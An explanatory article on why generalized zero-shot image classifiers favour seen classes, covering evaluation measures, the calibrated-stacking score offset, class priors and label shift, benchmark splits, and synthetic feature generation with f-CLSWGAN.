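# Why classifiers favour the classes they were trained on, and what corrects it

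## Seen and unseen classes, and how the bias is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a list, such as "horse" or "tiger". Developers usually train it on pictures labelled with their class, but for many classes, such as rare species and new products, labelled pictures are scarce or missing. In zero-shot learning, a branch of machine learning that addresses this shortage, the classifier gets labelled pictures of some classes, the *seen* classes, and only a description of the others, the *unseen* classes.

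For years researchers tested these classifiers only on pictures of unseen classes, with only those classes allowed as answers. In *generalized zero-shot learning*, a picture may belong to a seen or an unseen class, and every class is a possible answer. This is closer to ordinary use, because the classes with labelled training pictures tend to be the common ones. It is also much harder, because classifiers tend to assign pictures of unseen classes to seen ones. This seen-class bias drew little attention until Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues measured it in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016).

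### How a classifier scores a class without examples

A child who knows horses, and has heard that a zebra looks like a horse with black and white stripes, can recognise a zebra at first sight. Pourpanah, Abdar and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods*, use this example to explain that a classifier needs a numerical description of every class it may have to name. Some descriptions are lists of attributes that people write by hand, which are accurate but take a lot of work. Others are word vectors, lists of numbers that a program computes from how a word occurs in a large body of text. These take little work but are noisier.

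Suppose the descriptions have three attributes: hooves, stripes and claws. Horse is (1, 0, 0), tiger is (0, 1, 1) and zebra is (1, 1, 0). From labelled pictures of horses and tigers, the model learns a function that estimates the three attributes from a picture. For a zebra photograph, the estimates might be (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). The squared distance from that point is 0.06 to zebra, 0.66 to horse and 1.66 to tiger. The model picks the nearest description and labels the photograph "zebra", although it had no zebra pictures in training.

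The model can also get this toy case wrong. In the training pictures, every hoofed animal was plain and every striped animal had claws, so the model had no example of hooves and stripes together. If it gives a zebra picture too low a score for stripes and returns (0.9, 0.3, 0.1), the distance is 0.11 to horse and 0.51 to zebra, and the zebra is classified as a horse. Pourpanah and colleagues call this problem projection domain shift, in which a function fitted to pictures of seen classes puts pictures of unseen classes in the wrong place.

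The space in which the comparison happens need not consist of attributes. Liu, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Zero-Shot Learning with Deep Calibration Network*, train one network $\phi$ for pictures and another, $\psi$, for descriptions, so that both produce points in a common space. The score of class $c$ for picture $x$ is

$$f_c(x) = \mathrm{sim}(\phi(x), \psi(a_c)),$$

where $a_c$ is the class description and sim is a measure of similarity, for instance the cosine of the angle between the two points.

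Another method starts with a trained classifier and computes weights for the unseen classes. In *CAST*, Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026) fit a linear map from the text descriptions of seen classes to the classifier's weights for those classes, then apply it to the descriptions of unseen classes. They warn that using the new weights alongside the old ones without adjustment causes a systematic bias towards seen classes, because the projected weights differ in scale from the trained ones. For example, a classifier trained on horses but not zebras can label a zebra "horse" even when its description of a zebra is usable, because its scores for horse are generally higher.

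### Logits, softmax, temperature and entropy

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a *logit*. In an ordinary neural network, the logit is the inner product of the class's weight vector and the picture's features, which are numbers the network computes from the picture. For example, a picture of a zebra might receive logits of 2 for horse, 1 for zebra and 0 for tiger.

*Softmax* turns logits $z_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

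$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}.$$

The number $\tau$ is the *temperature*, which is 1 unless somebody sets it otherwise. A higher temperature evens the probabilities out and a lower one sharpens them. *Entropy*, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, measures how spread out they are. With three classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 1.10, when each has a third. For the three logits above:

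| Temperature | Horse | Zebra | Tiger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 |

The model wrongly predicts "horse" in every row. Low entropy means only that the model is confident. Changing the temperature after training doesn't change the predictions, because temperature never changes the order of the classes. Liu and colleagues instead apply it during training, where it affects what the network learns. Subtracting a constant from the scores of only the seen classes does change the prediction here. With 1.5 subtracted from horse and tiger, zebra has the highest score, at 1 compared with 0.5 for horse.

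### Three kinds of shift, and three kinds of missing class

New classes are only one way the pictures a classifier sees in use can differ from its training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates *semantic shift*, where new categories appear, from *covariate shift*, where the same categories look different. A driving system trained on daytime scenes without bicycles faces semantic shift when it sees a bicycle and covariate shift when it sees familiar objects at night. Many researchers call a change of style or setting *domain shift*.

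Class proportions can also change, which is called *label shift*. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. The share $p(y)$ of each class changes, but the way each class looks, $p(x|y)$, does not. Under this assumption, if the new shares are known, the predictions can be corrected by multiplying each predicted probability by the ratio of the class's new share to its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. This fails for a new disease, because its old share was zero and the ratio is undefined. The paper uses COVID-19 as an example of a new class that arrives while the proportions of the old ones are also changing.

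Such combinations are probably the normal case. *Towards Recognizing Unseen Categories in Unseen Domains* (Mancini, Akata and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that trains on photographs and cartoons of horses and elephants and must then recognise a giraffe in a painting. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, too narrow an assumption for common adaptation tasks. Generalized zero-shot learning always changes the class proportions, because any share that goes to the unseen classes reduces the share of the seen ones.

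Terminology varies between papers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats "label shift" as another name for semantic shift, while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) includes new classes in feature shift, its term for covariate shift.

A class without labelled examples can also be either unseen or absent. Zebra is an *unseen* class if the model has a description of it and may give it as an answer. It is an *absent* class if the model learned it from labelled pictures in an earlier stage of training (pre-training), but a later stage on other animals (fine-tuning) left it out. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) studies absent classes and uses "absent" and "unseen" interchangeably, though it stresses that the model did see these classes in pre-training. The distinction matters because a remedy for an absent class may only have to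 recover what the model already learned.

If "zebra" is not on the list of answers, it is an *unknown* class. Adjusting the scores cannot then produce the right name, so the best the classifier can do is decline to answer. Open-set recognition, the field that deals with this problem, groups all such classes into a single outlier class.

### The standard datasets and the Proposed Split

Most of the evidence on seen-class bias comes from a few collections of pictures with attribute lists:

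- Animals with Attributes (AwA) has 50 animal classes, 40 seen and 10 unseen.
- AwA2 has the same 50 classes with 37,322 new pictures, which researchers may copy freely, as they may not with the originals.
- CUB has 200 kinds of bird, 150 seen and 50 unseen.
- SUN has 717 kinds of scene, 645 seen and 72 unseen.
- aPY, short for Attribute Pascal and Yahoo, has 32 classes of objects and animals, 20 seen and 12 unseen.

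For some time, it was doubtful whether all the "unseen" classes in these datasets were really unseen. Most zero-shot methods take their features from a pretrained network, usually one trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of 1,000 classes with about 1,000 labelled pictures each. If an unseen class such as zebra is among those 1,000, labelled pictures of zebras have already shaped the features. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, checked the usual test classes against the ImageNet list and found 6 of the 10 unseen classes of AwA on it, 7 of the 12 of aPY, 6 of the 72 of SUN and 1 of the 50 of CUB.

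Their remedy, the *Proposed Split*, keeps the number of seen and unseen classes but chooses unseen classes that are not in ImageNet-1K. This reverses the textbook example, since horse is an unseen class in AwA2 and zebra, which is in ImageNet-1K, cannot be. The new split also sets aside pictures of seen classes for testing. The old split did not, so researchers could not use it to measure accuracy on both seen and unseen classes. In AwA2, 23,527 pictures are for training, 5,882 for testing on seen classes and 7,913 for testing on unseen ones.

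Accuracy on AwA and AwA2 fell sharply under the new splits. On AwA2, with only unseen classes as possible answers, the method ALE fell from 80.3% to 62.5% and SAE from 80.7% to 54.1%. On CUB, where only one test class had overlapped, ALE rose from 53.2% to 54.9%. On aPY, 7 of the 12 test classes had overlapped, but most methods scored higher on the new split, with ALE rising from 30.9% to 39.7%. The new test classes can be easier or harder to tell apart than the old ones, so the overlap may not explain the whole fall on AwA2. But Xian and colleagues had noticed that every method did better on the overlapping classes than on the others within the old splits, which suggests that the overlap explains part of the fall.

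Overlap between the pretraining classes and the unseen classes does not always affect results much. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) compares two networks on Office31, a collection of pictures of office objects. One was trained on all of ImageNet, and the other on ImageNet without the classes treated as unseen. Their results differed only marginally.

The Proposed Split ensures only that the unseen classes are not in ImageNet-1K. All ten unseen classes of AwA2 are in the larger ImageNet collection of some 21,000 classes (*Rethinking Knowledge Graph Propagation for Zero-Shot Learning*, 2018). The split works for methods that start from ImageNet-1K weights, such as the one in *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025). It does not work for vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from huge undisclosed collections of captioned pictures.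 Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, consider it almost certain that CLIP has seen the usual benchmark classes. After they made CLIP unlearn those classes, the performance of 13 methods for adapting it with a few labelled examples fell by 55% on average. Unlearning could have damaged the model more broadly, but they saw a similar trend in models they trained from scratch without those classes.

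### Four accuracies and the harmonic mean

Chao and colleagues define four accuracies, which differ in which classes the test pictures show and which classes the classifier may choose from. $S$ is the set of seen classes, $U$ is the set of unseen classes and $T$ is both together. $A_{U\to U}$ is the accuracy on pictures of unseen classes when only unseen classes are possible answers, as in the older zero-shot test. $A_{S\to S}$ is the accuracy on pictures of seen classes when only seen classes are possible answers. $A_{U\to T}$ and $A_{S\to T}$ are the accuracies on pictures of unseen and seen classes, respectively, when every class is a possible answer.

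The difference between $A_{U\to U}$ and $A_{U\to T}$ isolates the bias. If the scores stay the same, adding the seen classes to the possible answers cannot correct a wrong answer. The drop in accuracy therefore comes entirely from pictures whose correct class scored higher than every other unseen class but lower than a seen class.

Xian and colleagues average accuracy over classes, so that each class counts equally however many pictures it has. AwA2 has 1,645 pictures of horses and 100 of moles. Their results for two methods on AwA2, in per cent, show how much the score depends on the choice of measure. ConSE describes a picture by a weighted average of the descriptions of the seen classes it most resembles, and DeViSE learns a linear map from pictures to descriptions.

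| Method | $A_{U\to U}$ | $A_{U\to T}$ | $A_{S\to T}$ | Ordinary mean of the last two | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSE | 44.5 | 0.5 | 90.6 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| DeViSE | 59.7 | 17.1 | 74.7 | 45.9 | 27.8 |

ConSE can tell the unseen animals apart fairly often, yet it almost never names one once the seen animals are on the list. The ordinary mean hides this and puts the two methods level. H, the *harmonic mean*, does not. For seen accuracy $s$ and unseen accuracy $u$, both with every class as a possible answer,

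$$H = \frac{2su}{s+u}.$$

For ConSE, the harmonic mean H is 2 × 90.6 × 0.5 / 91.1, or about 1.0. H cannot exceed twice the smaller of the two accuracies, so high accuracy on one group cannot make up for low accuracy on the other.

H is now usually the main result reported in this field. It gives seen and unseen classes equal weight, whatever their actual frequencies, so it does not measure the share of pictures a classifier would get right in use. If 95% of the pictures showed seen classes, ConSE would be right about 86% of the time and DeViSE about 72%. A high H matters only to someone who cares about the unseen classes more than their frequency alone would justify.

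Comparing H between two methods is fair only if both had the same information. An *inductive* method learns only from labelled pictures of seen classes. A *transductive* method also uses unlabelled pictures from the test distribution, including pictures of unseen classes. Pourpanah and colleagues object that this violates the premise that the classes are unseen, and that in practice nobody can count on having unlabelled pictures of every new class. Some methods fall in between. Liu and colleagues use descriptions of the unseen classes during training but no pictures of them, so their method is not transductive in this sense, but it still requires knowing in advance which classes will appear.

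## The 2016 experiment that exposed the bias, and the score offset that reduced it

Before 2016, a few researchers had let their classifiers choose among seen and unseen classes, but they tested only on pictures of unseen classes or used only a handful of classes. Chao and colleagues ran a fuller test on AwA and CUB. They set aside 20% of the pictures of seen classes, trained on the rest, and tested on the set-aside pictures together with pictures of the unseen classes. They had five existing zero-shot methods score every class for each picture and chose the class with the highest score, a rule they call *direct stacking*.

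Two of the methods, DAP and IAP, estimate attributes as an intermediate step. A third is ConSE, described earlier. SynC uses the class descriptions to build a classifier for each unseen class out of shared base classifiers. It comes in two versions: SynC-ovo trains each seen class separately against all the others, while SynC-struct trains them together so that the right class outscores the rest by a margin. These are their accuracies in per cent:

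| Method | AwA: $A_{U\to U}$ | $A_{U\to T}$ | $A_{S\to T}$ | CUB: $A_{U\to U}$ | $A_{U\to T}$ | $A_{S\to T}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 51.1 | 2.4 | 77.9 | 38.8 | 4.0 | 55.1 |
| IAP | 56.3 | 1.7 | 76.8 | 36.5 | 1.0 | 69.4 |
| ConSE | 63.7 | 9.5 | 75.9 | 35.8 | 1.8 | 69.9 |
| SynC-ovo | 70.1 | 0.3 | 67.3 | 53.0 | 8.4 | 66.5 |
| SynC-struct | 73.4 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 54.4 | 13.2 | 72.0 |

When the list of candidate classes included the seen classes, SynC-struct's accuracy on unseen classes fell from 73.4% to 0.4% on AwA and from 54.4% to 13.2% on CUB. Adding the unseen classes to the list lowered accuracy on seen classes by no more than one percentage point for any method, and SynC-struct stayed at 81.0% on AwA.

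The added difficulty of choosing from a longer list of answers can't explain this result, because random guessing among the 50 AwA classes would be right 2% of the time, and three of the five methods did worse than that on unseen classes. Unfamiliar features can't explain it either, because Chao and colleagues used the old split of AwA, which overlaps with ImageNet-1K. Labelled pictures of most of the "unseen" animals had therefore already shaped the features, yet the classifiers built on those features almost never named an unseen class.

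### Why seen classes score higher

Chao and colleagues attribute the bias to missing negative examples. Training uses only labelled pictures of seen classes. It raises the horse score on pictures of horses and lowers it on pictures of other seen animals, which serve as negative examples for "horse". Zebra is an unseen class, scored from a description, so training neither lowers the horse score nor raises the zebra score on pictures of zebras. As a result, a zebra picture tends to get a higher score for horse than for zebra.

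This account only partly explains the differences between methods. Both versions of SynC collapse on AwA, so how a method uses its negative examples seems to matter little there. DAP is harder to explain because it learns to predict attributes rather than classes. Its predictor for stripes gets all the animals without stripes as negative examples, but it never sees an example of stripes together with hooves. The explanation therefore has to cover missing combinations of attributes as well as missing classes.

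If the explanation is right, CUB should show a weaker bias than AwA. Each seen bird class in CUB has 149 others as negative examples, many of them similar to the unseen birds, while AwA has only 40 seen animal classes, most of them very different from one another. The results for SynC-struct fit this prediction: it keeps 24% of its unseen accuracy on CUB and under 1% on AwA. ConSE shows the opposite pattern, keeping 5% on CUB and 15% on AwA. This may be because ConSE describes a picture with a weighted average of seen-class descriptions. If it is confident that the picture shows one particular seen class, that average is almost identical to the class's own description, so ConSE chooses that class. Missing negatives could explain the misplaced confidence, but how much that confidence reduces unseen accuracy depends on the method.

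Better support comes from classifiers that Chao and colleagues trained with labelled pictures of every class. These were well balanced under direct stacking, without any correction. But the extra pictures served as both positive examples for the new classes and negative examples for the old ones, so we can't tell from the comparison which made the difference.

Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu (2018), in *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, offer another explanation, which is that models estimate the attributes of seen classes with less error. If a model was trained on horses but not zebras, a new picture of a horse will usually be closer to the training pictures than a picture of a zebra, because animals usually differ less within a species than between species. In AwA2, the variance of the picture features between classes is about 1.7 times the variance within them. This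 explains the lower accuracy on unseen classes, but not why nearly all the wrong answers are seen classes. For that, the errors must also lean towards the descriptions the model learned to produce in training.

These explanations are compatible with each other and with the one Heyden and colleagues give for computed classifier weights, which differ in scale from trained ones. Under all of them, seen classes should score too high relative to other classes.

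### Subtracting a constant from the seen classes

The correction that Chao and colleagues propose, *calibrated stacking*, subtracts an offset $\gamma$ from the score of every seen class before choosing the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in S \cup U} \left( f_c(x) - \gamma\, \mathbb{1}[c \in S] \right).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c \in S]$ is 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. With $\gamma = 0$, the rule is direct stacking. If $\gamma$ is large enough, every picture goes to an unseen class, as in the older zero-shot test, and if it is negative enough, every picture goes to a seen class, as in an ordinary classifier. The rule needs no retraining and works with any method that gives each class a score.

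Suppose the offset is 0.1. A picture of a zebra scores 0.62 for horse and 0.55 for zebra. The offset lowers the horse score to 0.52, so the classifier now correctly answers "zebra". But suppose a picture of a horse scores 0.64 for horse and 0.58 for zebra. The classifier was right without the offset, which lowers the horse score to 0.54 and makes it wrongly answer "zebra".

The offset switches an answer to an unseen class only when the best seen class leads the best unseen class by less than $\gamma$. In the example, this lead is 0.07 for the zebra picture and 0.06 for the horse picture, so any offset large enough to correct the zebra picture also causes the horse picture to be misclassified. The offset works well when pictures of seen classes usually have larger leads than pictures of unseen classes.

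The offset also leaves the order of scores within each group unchanged. If zebra and giraffe are both unseen classes and a zebra picture scores higher for giraffe, no offset can produce the right answer. $A_{U\to U}$ is therefore a ceiling on unseen accuracy, and $A_{S\to S}$ is a ceiling on seen accuracy. *What Must Replay Preserve?* (2026) relies on the same fact in class-incremental learning, where a model learns groups of classes one after another. Giving each group its own offset does not change how accurately the model chooses within the correct group.

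### The offset as a class prior

Chao and colleagues suggest reading $\gamma$ as the prior likelihood that a picture comes from an unseen class. The arithmetic supports this if the scores are logits. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that adding a constant to one class's logit multiplies that class's odds against any other class by the exponential of the constant. With the earlier logits of 2 for horse and 1 for zebra, the odds are $e^{1}$, or 2.7 to 1 in favour of horse. Subtracting 1.5 from horse's logit multiplies the odds by $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22, which makes them 0.61 to 1.

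The correction for label shift works the same way. Suppose one group of classes made up 90% of the training pictures but makes up half of the pictures the classifier sees in use. The group's odds against the other group should fall from 9:1 to 1:1, which requires an offset of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

*Logit adjustment*, a standard correction for classes with unequal numbers of examples, subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains. This fails for unseen classes, as it does for a new disease, because their training frequency is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the correction would raise the logit of every unseen class to plus infinity, and the classifier would assign every picture of a horse to an unseen class.

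Somebody therefore has to choose the prior. In *Zero-Shot Logit Adjustment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) treat generalized zero-shot learning as extreme class imbalance, but they set the balance between seen and unseen classes with a tunable number rather than computing it from data. *Revealing the Proximate Long-Tail Distribution in Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2023) uses the true frequencies for seen classes but has to approximate those of unseen classes from the attributes of seen ones. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that even when every class has examples, a trained model's effective prior can differ from the class frequencies in its training data, and estimates that prior from the model's own predictions.

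The interpretation of the offset as a prior is also incomplete. Many zero-shot methods use cosine similarities as scores, and a difference of 0.1 between two cosines has no fixed meaning in terms of odds. Researchers usually choose the offset that gives the highest H, which ignores how common seen and unseen classes are. Such an offset mostly corrects a flaw in the scores. If 95% of the pictures in use showed seen classes, the offset that gave the most correct answers would probably be smaller than the one that gave the highest H.

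### Choosing the offset without pictures of unseen classes

No pictures of unseen classes are available for tuning the offset, so Chao and colleagues treat some seen classes as if they were unseen. They divide the seen classes into five groups, train on four, and use the fifth as the pretend unseen classes. They also hold out some pictures from the four training groups, so that the validation test includes both kinds of class. They repeat this five times, leaving out a different group each time, and average the results.

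They used this procedure to choose each method's settings by its performance over all offsets. Le Cacheux and colleagues used a similar procedure to find a single offset. On AwA2, they trained on 27 of the 40 seen classes, held out the other 13, and chose the $\gamma$ that gave the highest H. Then they retrained the model on all 40 seen classes and used that $\gamma$ in the real test.

They also retuned the *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model simple. A stronger penalty makes the model depend less on which classes were in the training data. This helps with unseen classes up to a point, but tends to lower accuracy on seen classes. Earlier researchers had tuned the penalty for unseen classes alone. When both groups matter, a somewhat weaker penalty should work better. In the main experiments, the retuned penalty was weaker in all but one of the cases where it differed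 from the earlier choice.

These are the average values of H for eight methods:

| Dataset | No offset | With offset | With offset and retuned regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 28.5 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| AwA2 | 28.2 | 56.7 | 57.1 |
| SUN | 21.3 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| aPY | 15.7 | 32.1 | 31.8 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the offset. On AwA2 it doubled the average, and the worst method with an offset (47.3) beat the best one without (44.3). These results use the Proposed Split, so overlap with ImageNet-1K can't explain them.

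The offset also changed how the methods ranked. On AwA2, ESZSL ranked second of eight without an offset and seventh with one. A simple linear map from descriptions to picture features came first both times, ahead of more elaborate methods. Comparisons of H without an offset therefore largely measure how well balanced each method's scores are, and a single offset can correct that balance afterwards.

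All this assumes that the held-out classes resemble the real unseen ones, which they don't in aPY. On that dataset, DeViSE averaged 55.2% on the held-out classes but 29.0% on the real unseen classes, with only unseen classes as possible answers in both cases. Retuning the regularisation slightly lowered the average there. The offset still doubled H, which suggests that even badly matched held-out classes can show roughly how far to lower the seen classes' scores.

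Changing the test pictures can make a tuned offset wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) added noise that people can't notice but that is designed to cause errors. Accuracy collapsed at the offset that had been best for clean pictures. The models still did fairly well at other offsets, which means that much of the apparent damage came from a shift in the best offset. The researchers then designed an attack that widens the gap between scores for seen and unseen classes, and it destroyed accuracy at every offset. The two attacks would have looked the same in a test at one fixed offset.

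### The seen-unseen accuracy curve

To compare methods without committing to one offset, Chao and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ across its whole range and plotted seen accuracy against unseen accuracy at each value. At one end of the curve, seen accuracy is $A_{S\to S}$ and unseen accuracy is zero. At the other end, unseen accuracy is $A_{U\to U}$ and seen accuracy is zero. The area under this *seen-unseen accuracy curve* summarises the trade-off in one number, and a perfect classifier would have an area of 1.

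Since neither accuracy can exceed its ceiling, the area can't exceed $A_{S\to S} \times A_{U\to U}$. It reaches that product only if some offset separates the two groups perfectly. For SynC-struct on AwA, the product is 0.810 × 0.734, or 0.59. The measured area was 0.55 or 0.58, depending on how Chao and colleagues tuned the method's other settings. The comparison is rough because the tuning also affects the two accuracies, but it suggests that the scores already separated seen from unseen animals quite well, even though direct stacking got only 0.4% of the unseen ones right. On CUB, the area was 0.36 and the product 0.40.

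A method can have a larger area than another and still do worse at the offset in use. In a test by Le Cacheux and colleagues on AwA2, DeViSE had a larger area than SJE (0.538 compared with 0.529) but a lower H (55.0 compared with 59.4). The area includes every trade-off, even extreme ones that few people would want, while H describes a single point on the curve.

### Comparison with novelty detection

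In 2013, Socher and colleagues proposed giving each picture a novelty score, then choosing only among unseen classes if the score is high and only among seen classes if it is low. Chao and colleagues tested two of Socher's novelty scores. One models each seen class as a Gaussian distribution in the space of class descriptions and counts a picture as novel if it is improbable under all of them. The other, LoOP, compares a picture's distance to its nearest training examples with how closely packed those examples are.

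Varying the novelty threshold also produces a seen-unseen curve, so the area under it can be compared with the area for the offset. With SynC-struct on AwA, the area was 0.424 for the Gaussian score, 0.373 for LoOP and 0.583 for the offset. On CUB, the areas were 0.199, 0.224 and 0.356, respectively. The offset gave the largest area with every zero-shot method tested.

The offset also acts as a novelty detector. If the novelty score is the best unseen score minus the best seen score, the two-step procedure picks the same top class as calibrated stacking. The experiment therefore compares different ways of measuring novelty. The Gaussian and LoOP scores measure only how unusual a picture is among seen classes. The offset also uses how well the picture fits a particular unseen class, and Chao and colleagues add that it keeps the distinctions the original methods learned between classes. Their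 result is evidence against these two detectors, not against the two-step approach in general, and later researchers built stronger detectors.

### What better class descriptions add

To find out how much of the remaining error comes from poor descriptions, Chao and colleagues replaced each class's description with an idealised one, the average of the network's features over pictures of that class. This is no longer zero-shot learning, since it requires pictures of the unseen classes, but it shows how well a method could do if its descriptions matched what the classes look like.

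The table below shows the area under the seen-unseen curve for AwA, CUB and ImageNet-2K, which combines the 1,000 seen classes of ImageNet-1K with 1,000 unseen ones. The ordinary descriptions were word vectors for ImageNet-2K and attribute lists for AwA and CUB. For comparison, the last row shows classifiers trained with labelled pictures of all classes.

| Class descriptions | AwA | CUB | ImageNet-2K |
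|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes or word vectors | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Average of 1 picture | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Average of 10 pictures | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Average of all training pictures | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| None: trained on labels for all classes | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

On ImageNet-2K, idealised descriptions raised the area from 0.04 to 0.25, about two thirds of the way to the fully trained classifier. No offset could have produced this gain, because the area already covers every offset. The word vectors didn't contain enough information about what the classes look like. Chao and colleagues also ran the test on the full ImageNet collection, with 20,345 unseen classes, where the area was 0.006 with word vectors and 0.067 with idealised descriptions.

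Attribute lists work much better than word vectors, but a few pictures per class work better still. A hand-made attribute list was worth slightly more than one picture per class on AwA and about two on CUB. Heyden and colleagues estimate that the text descriptions in CAST, a more recent system, are worth about two labelled pictures per class on AwA2.

How much each problem matters thus depends on the dataset. On AwA, the ordinary descriptions were good enough for an offset to turn a near-total failure into a usable classifier, but the ImageNet-2K classifier still can't tell most of the new classes apart after the bias is corrected.

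### The offset in 2026

Researchers still use the 2016 rule, including for classes missing from fine-tuning data. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply it unchanged outside image classification in *Hyperbolic Multimodal Generative Representation Learning for Generalized Zero-Shot Multimodal Information Extraction*. Their system, HMGRL, uses a text and its picture to predict an entity's type, such as person or country, or the relation between two entities. They choose the offset on validation data. On relations in Twitter posts, HMGRL reached 49.5% accuracy on seen types and 37.9% on unseen ones. They did not test the system without the offset, so its effect on these accuracies is unknown.

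An offset adjusts the scores of all unseen classes equally, so unseen classes that get systematically lower scores than others remain at a disadvantage. One remedy is an extra training objective that evens out the scores of unseen classes on synthetic examples. Removing this objective reduced overall accuracy on the relations task from 42.6% to 39.8%.

The curve is also used in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026), which studies new combinations of familiar attributes and objects. The paper varies an offset and reports the area under the resulting curve, along with the harmonic mean.

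CAST, which computes classifier weights for new classes from text, reduces the bias in a different way. Heyden and colleagues apply softmax separately to the seen and the unseen classes, then choose the top class from whichever group has the higher top probability. Suppose the two best seen logits are 6 and 5, the two best unseen logits are 2 and 0, and all others are negligible. Direct stacking would choose the seen class with logit 6. But the top probability is 0.73 among seen classes and 0.88 among unseen ones, so CAST chooses the unseen class with logit 2. Each group has its own temperature, which developers can tune on held-out seen classes, much as they would tune an offset.

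On AwA2, CAST reached 89.6% accuracy on seen classes and 46.2% on unseen ones, for an H of 60.9. In the same comparison, ConSE reached 96.1% on seen classes and 3.0% on unseen ones, and COSTA, another older method, reached 96.1% and 0.0%. CAST's accuracy on unseen classes is still lower when seen classes are also possible answers. With only unseen classes as possible answers, it usually got between 60% and 80% of their pictures right, depending on the networks used.

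## Synthetic examples for the unseen classes

Developers can add synthetic examples of the unseen classes to the training data, rather than correcting the scores after training with an offset. If a classifier favours "horse" because it had no pictures of zebras, for example, they can generate examples of zebras. *Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) introduced f-CLSWGAN, on which many later systems build.

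Developers first use pictures of the seen classes to train a *generator*, a network that turns a class description into image features. They then use the generator to produce synthetic features from the description of each unseen class, and train an ordinary classifier on these together with the real features of the seen classes.

Training on synthetic examples should remove the part of the bias that comes from missing negative examples. Synthetic zebras lower the horse score on zebra-like features and give the zebra class positive examples. But they add no new information about what zebras look like, because the generator produces them from a description of zebras and what it learned about other animals.

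### How f-CLSWGAN makes features

The generator $G$ takes a class description $a$, such as the 85 attributes of an AwA class, and an equally long list $z$ of random numbers. It returns 2,048 numbers, in the same format as the features that ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet-1K, extracts from a real picture. Running $G$ again with the same description and new random numbers gives another example of the same class.

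A second network, the critic $D$, scores how real a feature looks for a given description. Training raises the critic's scores for real features $x$ and lowers them for synthetic features $\tilde{x} = G(z, a)$, while it adjusts the generator to raise the scores of its own output. The critic maximises, and the generator minimises,

$$L_{WGAN} = E[D(x,a)] - E[D(\tilde{x},a)] - \lambda E[(\lVert\nabla D(\hat{x},a)\rVert - 1)^2].$$

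The difference between the first two terms approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the synthetic points would have to move to match the real ones. The last term keeps the critic's slope close to 1 at points $\hat{x}$ between real and synthetic features. Without it, the critic could widen the difference by scaling up all its scores.

Realistic features can still be poor training data, for instance if synthetic horses lie too close to synthetic deer. Xian and colleagues therefore added a classification loss. A softmax classifier, trained beforehand on real features of seen classes, estimates the probability $P(y|\tilde{x})$ that a synthetic feature belongs to its intended class $y$. The generator minimises

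$$L_{WGAN} + \beta L_{CLS}, \qquad L_{CLS} = -E[\log P(y|\tilde{x})],$$

with $\beta = 0.01$. Both losses use seen classes only.

With sentences as descriptions, generating whole pictures lowered H on CUB from 45.1 to 31.9, while generating features raised it to 54.0. The pictures often looked like birds but lacked the details that distinguish one species from another.

### Gains, and the cost in seen accuracy

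Xian and colleagues trained older scoring methods with and without the synthetic features. They also trained a plain softmax classifier, which needs examples of every class and so cannot work without them. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Method | Synthetic features | AwA: $A_{U\to U}$ | $A_{U\to T}$ | $A_{S\to T}$ | H | CUB: $A_{U\to U}$ | $A_{U\to T}$ | $A_{S\to T}$ | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
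| DeViSE | no | 54.2 | 13.4 | 68.7 | 22.4 | 52.0 | 23.8 | 53.0 | 32.8 |
| DeViSE | yes | 66.9 | 35.0 | 62.8 | 45.0 | 60.3 | 52.2 | 42.4 | 46.7 |
| ALE | no | 59.9 | 16.8 | 76.1 | 27.5 | 54.9 | 23.7 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| ALE | yes | 68.2 | 47.6 | 57.2 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 40.2 | 59.3 | 47.9 |
| Softmax | yes | 68.2 | 57.9 | 61.4 | 59.6 | 57.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 | 49.7 |

ALE's H nearly doubled on AwA, but its accuracy on seen classes fell by 19 percentage points. On CUB, ALE's seen-class accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, while DeViSE's fell by more than 10.

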